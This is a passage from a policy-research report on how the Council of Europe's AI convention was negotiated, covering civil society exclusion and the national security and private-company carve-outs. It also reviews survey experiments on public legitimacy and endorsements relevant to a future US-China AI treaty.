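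The routine Schneider promised seems to have broken down within months. By June, according to Euractiv, the committee was planning four or five informal drafting meetings but only one full session before it adopted the text. Hoxtell found that observers had little time to study the drafts. The drafting group's papers were confidential, so observers had trouble consulting their own members about them. Some repeated their written comments aloud at full sessions to make sure delegates had noticed them.

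The excluded groups considered this a step backwards. Verfassungsblog's *The Council of Europe Creates a Black Box for AI Policy* pointed out that civil society had attended every meeting of the advisory committee for two years. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a campaign and research group, objected in *The CoE Convention on AI* that countries outside the Council of Europe could help draft its treaty while European civil society could not. In Access Now's *Civil Society Statement on the Council of Europe Convention on AI* (2023), observers asked negotiators to base the new text on the advisory committee's final report, which would have preserved some of the observers' earlier work.

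### What observers and experts contributed

Civil society still influenced some of the wording. Hoxtell credits it with the requirement in Article 16 that governments assess the risks AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and with language on environmental assessments in the explanatory report. Hoxtell's source for the Article 16 claim is an interview with a civil society representative. The January 2023 meeting report shows that Schneider had proposed a general duty to assess risks, so the observers were probably strengthening an idea that already had support.

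The treaty's central definition, that of an AI system, came from experts outside the negotiations. Article 2 takes it from the OECD, which had revised it in November 2023. According to the explanatory report, the drafters chose it for the quality of the OECD's work and because they wanted different countries' rules to use the same terms.

The Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, helped design a detailed method for assessing an AI system's effects on human rights. In January 2023 the committee decided to keep the method separate from the treaty and make it non-binding, so governments can ratify the convention without using it. This let the specialists keep working after the diplomats had finished, and the committee published the method in November 2024.

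### National security

Under Article 3(2) of the convention (Council of Europe, 2024), a party "shall not be required to apply" the treaty to AI activities that protect its national security interests, though it may choose to. Article 3(4) excludes national defence from the treaty altogether. The drafters took that wording from the Council of Europe's statute, which excludes defence from all the organisation's work.

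The national security exclusion came mainly from EU governments. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it exempted military uses of AI but did not mention national security. Member states insisted on adding an exemption for national security, because the EU's founding treaties leave it to each country. The Commission also needed these governments' authorisation to negotiate the convention, and they gave it no mandate to include national security.

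The United States took the opposite view, according to Hoxtell. American officials wanted the treaty to cover national security so that a government that disregards human rights, such as China's, could not join without accepting limits on its security services. They also thought that states that respect human rights should not use security as an excuse. They conceded when the EU would not change its position. The American position is surprising for a country with such large intelligence services, and the evidence for it is two interviews, one with a government participant and one with a civil society representative.

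Governments' wish to keep control of their own security work therefore explains the exclusion fairly well. The agencies' own role is much less clear. Hoxtell identifies no intelligence or defence agency that asked for the clause, though agencies with programmes to protect may well have advised their governments in private. The closed drafting group probably made little difference, since EU governments had settled their position in Brussels.

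Campaigners fought the exclusion throughout. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law's *Council of Europe must not water down their human rights standards* (2023) presents a joint statement against blanket exemptions for defence and national security. After the text was final, SecurityWeek quoted Francesca Fanucci, a legal expert at the center, calling the convention's principles and obligations "so overbroad and fraught with caveats" that they raised serious questions about enforcement.

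The campaigners did win a condition in Article 3(2), which exempts activities on the understanding that they comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect democratic institutions. States already had those duties, so the condition adds little in law, but it makes it harder for a government to claim that the exemption lets it ignore them.

The explanatory report also narrows the exemption. The treaty covers ordinary police work unless national security is at stake, and it covers systems with both civilian and security uses when they are used for civilian purposes. During the negotiations, Digital Watch's *Convention on AI faces further dilution following deadlock in negotiations* had reported an exemption for law enforcement as well. But the convention does not define national security, and it creates no international body that could overrule a government's claim that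 an activity concerns national security.

### Private companies

Article 3(1)(a) applies the convention to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. The negotiators disagreed about all other companies. The European Commission wanted the treaty to cover them unless a state opted out. The United States would accept binding rules only for the public sector, because Congress had not passed a general AI law and President Biden could do little about private companies without one. Britain, Canada, Israel and Japan supported the American position.

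In mid-2023 the United States proposed letting each state declare whether, and how far, the treaty would apply beyond its public bodies. Euractiv noted that this would spare governments some embarrassment, since they could leave their companies out without announcing it. The dispute was still blocking the talks in January 2024. According to Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024), the United States and its four allies threatened not to sign if the treaty's obligations extended to private companies.

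| Version | Default for private companies | What a state has to declare |
|---|---|---|
| Commission's proposal | Covered | That it is opting out |
| American proposal | Not covered | Nothing, unless it wants to cover them |
| Final text, Article 3(1)(b) | The state must address the risks they create | Whether it will apply the treaty's rules to them or take "other appropriate measures" |

Hoxtell describes the result as a victory for the American approach. That is broadly right, but the final text is stronger than the American proposal because no party may ignore the private sector. The duty is still weak because the explanatory report accepts voluntary measures. A government might therefore comply by encouraging companies to follow a code of conduct.

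In the first declarations, states made this choice differently. Norway will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to private companies, and the EU will do so through the AI Act. Ukraine has chosen other measures but did not specify them in its declaration.

Companies needed little effort to get this outcome in Strasbourg, where the committee met. Meta, Microsoft and IBM were among the industry observers, but Hoxtell found that they said little because they expected the treaty to impose no new duties on them. Their attendance fell considerably after the committee released a draft in July 2023. They may have lobbied governments at home, which records of the negotiations would not show.

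Campaigners lost because five governments were prepared to stay out of the treaty. Secrecy does not explain the outcome well, since the United States presented its proposal at a full session of the committee and Euractiv published the wording within days. Campaigners knew about the proposal and objected loudly. ARTICLE 19's open letter *EU AI Convention must not contain rights carve outs* called on negotiators to cover the public and private sectors equally.

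### Signatures, ratifications and China

The Dutch government's treaty database listed 21 signatories in late October 2026, comprising 20 states and the EU (Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*). Only the EU had ratified the convention, on 15 May 2026. The convention is not in force because it needs five ratifications, including at least three by member states of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member of the Council, and its 27 countries have left signing to the Union, so the three member-state ratifications will probably have to come from countries such as Britain, Norway or Switzerland. Article 30 also requires a wait of at least three months after the fifth ratification.

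Six of the 11 non-member states that took part in the negotiations have not signed the convention: the Holy See, Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, Mexico and Peru.

China, India and Russia took no part in writing the convention. The Council of Europe had invited non-European states that shared its "values and aims", and some American officials saw the treaty partly as a tool in their rivalry with China. Under Article 31, a state that did not help write the convention needs an invitation from the Council of Europe to join, which can be issued only after the convention enters into force and if every party agrees.

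The convention is a poor guide to whether Washington and Beijing could reach an agreement. Countries that are mostly allies took about two years to settle a text that creates no new human rights and provides for no inspections. Parties report on their own conduct, first within two years of joining and periodically after that.

The convention's exclusions would also defeat the purpose of a treaty on frontier AI. Article 3(3) leaves out research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A limit on training would have to apply at that stage and cover both private developers and the data centres of security agencies.

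Negotiators could still borrow the OECD definition from the convention, since many governments already know it. They could also borrow the duty to declare publicly how a state will control its companies, which would be useful if the limit itself were the same for every state.

### Fewer voices or fewer signatures

Hoxtell concludes that restricted participation weakened the treaty's democratic legitimacy. This is a judgement about who should have taken part rather than a measure of public opinion, and probably few Europeans have heard of the drafting group. The criticism is still serious because Article 19 of the treaty asks governments to consult the public on important questions about AI.

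The main counterargument is that a stricter and more open process would have produced a treaty with fewer members. In a later policy brief, *Anchoring Global AI Governance*, Hoxtell (2025) accepts that the compromises on companies and national security were politically necessary for broad participation. The record supports this for the compromise on companies, since all five governments that had threatened to stay away signed within a year of the convention's opening.

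So far the concession has won signatures, but none of the five has ratified the convention, so it does not yet bind them. Hoxtell considers American ratification highly unlikely under President Trump. Only the EU has ratified, and it had wanted companies covered from the start. The concession could still prove worthwhile, since a future president could submit the convention to the Senate and the other four may follow the EU.

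The case for closing the drafting group is weaker. No government is reported to have threatened to leave if observers watched. The American request was a reason for caution, because the Council wanted the United States to sign. But the committee could have tried the observers' smaller request, which was to let a few of them attend in silence under the same confidentiality rules as the delegates. That would have given civil society more time to study the drafts and less reason to complain about how governments wrote them, though it would not have changed the American position on companies.

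## Experiments on who makes an agreement acceptable

Political scientists use survey experiments to change one fact about an agreement or organisation and see whether people's opinions change. Real treaties make such comparisons difficult. Nobody can rerun the Council of Europe's negotiations with observers in the drafting group to find out whether people would have trusted the treaty more. In Argentina's 1984 referendum, many who voted for the treaty the Pope had mediated were also tired of war, so it is hard to tell how much his mediation mattered. Most of the experiments on participation and endorsement concern subjects other than AI.

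### How a survey experiment works

Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg (2019), in *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations*, surveyed about 5,700 people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States in autumn 2016. They randomly assigned each person to a control group or one of six other groups. People in the control group rated their confidence in an international organisation from 0 to 10. The others did the same after reading a short positive statement about the organisation, for example that the United Nations holds its meetings about military conflicts in public.

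Because the statements are assigned at random, the groups should be alike on average in age, politics and everything else. If one group gives higher ratings than the control group, the statement is the likely cause. An ordinary poll cannot establish the cause. People who know that the UN meets in public might trust it more, but they may know this only because they already liked the UN and followed its work.

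The participants answered questions about the UN's work on military conflicts, its work on climate change, and the International Monetary Fund (IMF). These are the average effects across all three:

| What people read about the organisation | Increase in confidence, on a scale of 0 to 10 |
|---|---|
| It has good effects on democracy within countries | 0.53 |
| It makes decisions efficiently | 0.46 |
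| It makes decisions in the open | 0.43 |
| It distributes benefits equally | 0.38 |
| It solves problems effectively | 0.37 |
| It gives countries an equal say | 0.26 |

All six effects are too large to be easily explained by chance. They are modest, though the largest is about the same size as the gap in confidence between the UN Security Council and the IMF. The tests compared each group only with the control group, so the order of the effects in the table is less certain than the finding that every statement helped.

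The results also depended on the subject. Five of the six statements raised confidence in the IMF, but none had a clear effect on confidence in the UN's work on climate change, perhaps because the Paris Agreement was recent and people had already formed opinions. On military conflicts, only the two statements about democracy and openness made a clear difference. A treaty on frontier AI would probably be most like a security agreement, and governments usually negotiate those in secret.

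Dellmuth and Tallberg later extended the work to seven organisations in the same four countries. They again found that people cared about both how an organisation makes decisions and what it achieves.

### Letting outsiders in

None of the six statements was about outsiders joining a negotiation. *Effects of civil society involvement on popular legitimacy of global environmental governance* (Bernauer and Gampfer, 2013) reports three survey experiments on international climate policy that tested this more directly. People wanted environmental groups and scientific institutions to take part, but not businesses. This is some of the best evidence that including scientists makes an agreement more acceptable, though scientific institutions may depend on government funding.

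Bernauer and Gampfer also found that people react more to a change than to a settled practice. Support fell when governments excluded civil society and rose when they added it. The Council of Europe made the riskier kind of change by including civil society in its early work and then closing the drafting group. If the United States and China kept their talks closed from the start, they would probably lose less support than by closing open talks, and they could gain some by opening them later. Gampfer (2013), in *More Democratic Legitimacy through Civil Society Involvement in the UNFCCC Negotiations?*, recommended involving civil society more in countries where public support for ambitious climate policies is low.

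Governments' ratification decisions fit these results. In data on 178 environmental agreements and 154 countries from 1950 to 2011, countries were more likely to ratify agreements that gave outside groups more access to the parties' meetings. Those meetings take place after a treaty exists, however, so the data provide little evidence about access to the drafting.

The public may also care less about participation than campaigners do. Ghassim (2024), in *Perceptions of a Global Democratic Deficit*, ran survey experiments with about 42,000 people in 17 countries. Most did not think international bodies govern in a highly undemocratic way. A campaign group left out of the drafting would therefore have to explain to many people why that was a problem.

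### Generals, officials and hawks

Experiments suggest that security officials' opposition can hurt a treaty more than their support can help it. *Elite Military Cues and Public Opinion About the Use of Military Force*, by Golby, Feaver and Dropp, used almost 12,000 interviews with Americans. More people opposed a military intervention abroad when they learned that senior officers opposed it, and learning that officers supported an intervention raised public support by a smaller amount. If the same is true of treaties, a president should worry more about an intelligence chief who publicly doubts an AI agreement than about one who declines to praise it.

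Herzog, Baron and Gibbons, in *Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and Nuclear Ban Treaty*, studied the treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons, which the US government has tried to discredit since 2017. They showed official criticisms of the treaty to some of the 1,219 Americans in their experiment. Criticisms about security and institutional weaknesses were the most effective at turning people against the treaty, but had little effect on their existing opposition to nuclear weapons. Officials might similarly persuade voters that a particular AI treaty is dangerous without changing their wish for some limit on AI.

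Military endorsements may be most useful with people who distrust the usual campaigners. *A Call to Arms for Climate Change?* describes a large survey experiment in which conservatives were more likely to express concern about climate change when members of the armed forces presented it as a threat to national security.

Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018), in *The Ratification Premium*, examined whether hawkish presidents find it easier than dovish ones to get arms control treaties approved. They did not run an experiment. They built a mathematical model and compared it with the history of four treaties. In the model, a politician's satisfaction with military spending is

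(1 − m) + g × m / (m + f)

where m is the share of the country's resources that goes to the military, f is the adversary's share, and g measures how hawkish the politician is. The first part is what remains for everything else, and the second is the benefit of being strong relative to the adversary.

Suppose the adversary spends 25%. A politician with a g of 1 would also want to spend 25%, but a more dovish one with a g of 0.64 would prefer 15%. The dove would want to cut spending even if the adversary cheated. Senators know this, so they learn little when a dovish president assures them that the adversary will comply. They learn more from a well-informed hawk, who would accept cuts only if the adversary was likely to make them too.

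A dovish president can win such an endorsement by agreeing to higher military spending in areas the treaty does not cover. Kreps and colleagues call this extra spending the ratification premium. Richard Nixon and George W. Bush had no trouble getting their treaties approved. Barack Obama had to agree to a major modernisation of nuclear weapons to win approval for New START, a treaty with Russia. Jimmy Carter came close to a similar bargain over SALT II before a series of crises meant he would have had to concede too much.

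There were only four treaties, and relations with Moscow changed from one to the next, so a president's reputation may not explain the whole difference in price. If the argument also holds for AI, a president known for caution about AI might have to promise more money for military AI outside the treaty's limits, which would undo some of the treaty's benefit. Kreps and colleagues consider the backing of the Joint Chiefs of Staff necessary for an arms control treaty, but not always sufficient. Presidents can often appoint chiefs who share their views, and senators may discount the support of people the president chose.

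A hawk may also be less convincing abroad. *Reacting to the Olive Branch* reports two experiments on how Americans respond to peace offers from foreign leaders. Participants were more willing to cooperate with a foreign dove than with a foreign hawk, because they thought the dove was more sincere. Chinese officials might have the same doubts about an American hawk, but the experiments tested only Americans.

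Few Americans know enough about arms control to judge it without such guidance. For *Americans support arms control talks with Russia and China* (2024), Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf had the polling company Ipsos survey 1,000 US adults in autumn 2023. Only 15% were sure what New START was about, but 94% considered it important after reading a description. Of all respondents, 88% supported nuclear arms control talks with China, including 93% of Democrats and about 85% of Republicans.

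That support may not last through a political fight. Peace Research Center Prague's *New article on public support for arms control* describes later work in which the same researchers argue that people's views on arms control change easily because people rely on simple ideas and on signals from experts and politicians. In the 2023 survey, the most common reason for opposing talks with China was that it would cheat, chosen by 39% of opponents. That percentage is rough because only about 120 people opposed the talks, but it suggests that an intelligence agency's public assessment might have the most influence on whether people expect China to cheat.

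### Pope Leo and the two parties

At the end of May 2026, days after Pope Leo presented his encyclical on AI, The Economist/YouGov (2026) asked 1,604 American adults whether they agreed with two statements adapted from it. Of those polled, 83% agreed that AI does not feel joy or pain or know from within what love and friendship mean, and 61% agreed that people can embrace AI as long as they keep their capacity for relationship and love.

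The Catholic press reported these answers as agreement with the Pope, for example in Scanlon's *Pope has high favorability rating after AI encyclical*. But the pollsters had not told participants that the words came from him, so the poll could not measure his influence. Participants also agreed with more optimistic statements in the same poll. For example, 65% thought AI would open up new ways of doing things that nobody can imagine today. The pollsters could have turned the poll into an experiment by naming the Pope to a random half of the participants and comparing the two groups' answers.

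Pope Leo is at least popular enough to be a useful supporter. In the same poll, 55% of Americans had a favourable opinion of him and 23% an unfavourable one, a better net rating than any politician on the list. PRRI's *One Year In, Pope Leo XIV Reveals Political Divides Among U.S. Catholics* reports a similar favourable rating of 56%.

His popularity has begun to divide along party lines, however. Pew Research Center's *Most US Catholics view Pope Leo favorably* (2026) covers a survey of 9,750 American adults, according to Catholic Culture, which Pew carried out in the same week as the YouGov poll. It found that 78% of Catholics viewed him favourably, down from 84% a year earlier. Most of the change came from one party, as Pew Research Center's *More Catholic Democrats than Republicans View Pope Leo Favorably* (2026) shows:

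| US Catholics with a favourable view of Pope Leo | August 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans and those who lean Republican | 84% | 72% |
| Democrats and those who lean Democratic | 89% | 84% |

When Pope Leo and President Trump disagreed about the war with Iran, for example, YouGov (2026) found in April that 85% of Democrats agreed more with Leo, while 66% of Republicans agreed more with Trump and Vice President JD Vance. People may have chosen a side on the war first and judged the Pope accordingly, so the poll does not show that Leo changed anyone's mind.

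AI divides the parties much less. According to YouGov's *Trump's base keeps shrinking, plus polls on AI, Ebola, and more*, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought in May that AI was advancing too quickly. The Pope could support a treaty without asking either group to change its view. But these polls predate his public disagreement with Trump in September over whether AI's dangers are real, and some Republicans may now see AI as part of their quarrel.

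### Who should write the rules for AI

The best evidence on AI itself comes from Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025, they surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries, including the United States and China. They used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between two proposals that differ in several ways. Each proposal aimed either to protect people's safety or to promote innovation. Either governments or technology companies would develop it, and it would apply nationally or internationally. The researchers combined these features at random to estimate how much each one affected people's choices.

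Everyone compared nine pairs of proposals, on AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. Safety mattered most. People chose proposals that put safety first about 56% of the time and those that put innovation first about 44%, a difference of 12 percentage points. Overall they also preferred governments to companies and international rules to national ones, but these differences were only about a quarter as large. The countries varied considerably:

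| Country | Agreement that AI needs regulation (1 to 7) | Safety or innovation | Governments or companies | International or national rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.59 | No clear preference | Governments | National |
| United Kingdom | 5.54 | Safety | Governments | International |
| United States | 5.40 | Safety | Governments | No clear preference |
| Germany | 5.30 | Safety | Governments | International |
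| Brazil | 5.28 | Safety | Companies, slightly | International |
| South Africa | 5.07 | Safety | No clear preference | International |
| India | 4.77 | Safety | No clear preference | International |

The United States and China, which would have to lead a treaty, are the only countries in the sample where people did not prefer international rules. Lundgren and Tallberg compare this with trade and environmental policy, where opinions often follow a country's competitive position. Across the whole sample, even the less popular options got ratings above the middle of the scale, so the result does not mean that Americans and Chinese people reject an agreement. The preference for international rules was stronger for warfare than for the workplace or policing.

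Only about 61% of participants passed a difficult attention check. The results were much the same without those who failed, so careless answers probably did not create the preferences.

Lundgren and Tallberg gave people only two possible authors for the rules, governments and technology companies, so they did not test support for independent experts, security agencies or religious institutions. Companies were not a clear favourite in a 2024 poll cited by *Lost in Translation* (2025) either. People preferred that AI companies regulate AI, but only 21% trusted technology companies to regulate themselves. Perhaps people thought the companies knew the most but expected them to misuse the power. If so, they might welcome experts with the same knowledge who did not work for a company, though the poll does not show this.

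Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, again including the United States and China. People who saw AI as risky were more supportive of military AI, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. People with hawkish views on foreign policy were also more supportive. The survey did not establish why, but some people may think their own army should be the first to have a dangerous technology. A campaign that relied on frightening voters could therefore increase support for an arms race as well as for a treaty.

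Another experiment, *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, asked people how likely various agreements between the United States and China were over the next 100 years. Some participants first read about a possible existential threat and a national security team that unanimously recommended an immediate military strike. Only 38% of them authorised the strike. The participants who read this scenario put the chance of an agreement not to use AI to develop new biological or chemical weapons at 48%, compared with 39% in the control group. These forecasts don't measure whether participants thought such an agreement would be a good idea.

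### From survey answers to ratification

A half-point rise in public confidence does not win a president any votes in the Senate. Kreps and colleagues cite a Pew survey from December 2010, just before senators voted on New START, in which a majority of Americans supported the treaty but 83% had heard little or nothing about it. Senators who expect most voters to ignore a treaty are freer to follow their party or a colleague who knows the subject.

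Researchers disagree about how well survey experiments predict real behaviour. Dellmuth and colleagues cite comparisons in which experiments matched real outcomes well, and think their own experiment probably understates the effects, since people in real life hear such information repeatedly. *Bringing the Public Back In* is more sceptical. It argues that experiments on the political damage leaders suffer for backing down from a threat do not resemble the situations they are meant to represent.

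Someone in an experiment might read one sentence from a general endorsing a treaty and answer immediately, but during a real ratification debate the same person would hear retired generals, company executives and the president contradict one another for months. In Germany, Britain and the United States, Dellmuth and Tallberg tested messages about international organisations from governments, campaign groups and the organisations themselves. All three sources could change people's opinions, though not equally, so a treaty's opponents would also have persuasive people and groups on their side.

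Evidence from China is especially thin. Both AI surveys that included Chinese participants asked about policies, not about who had endorsed them. Some participants may also have hesitated to tell a polling company about their criticisms of their government's approach. Even accurate answers would be a weaker guide to a treaty's prospects in China than in the United States, because China's leaders do not need to win an election to ratify one.

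None of these experiments compared a security official, a religious leader and an independent scientist as supporters of the same agreement. Researchers could do so fairly easily by showing people in both countries a short draft AI treaty and randomly varying who is said to have helped write it. They should also include a version in which an intelligence chief opposes the treaty and the scientists support it, since negotiators are at least as likely to face that split as unanimous support.
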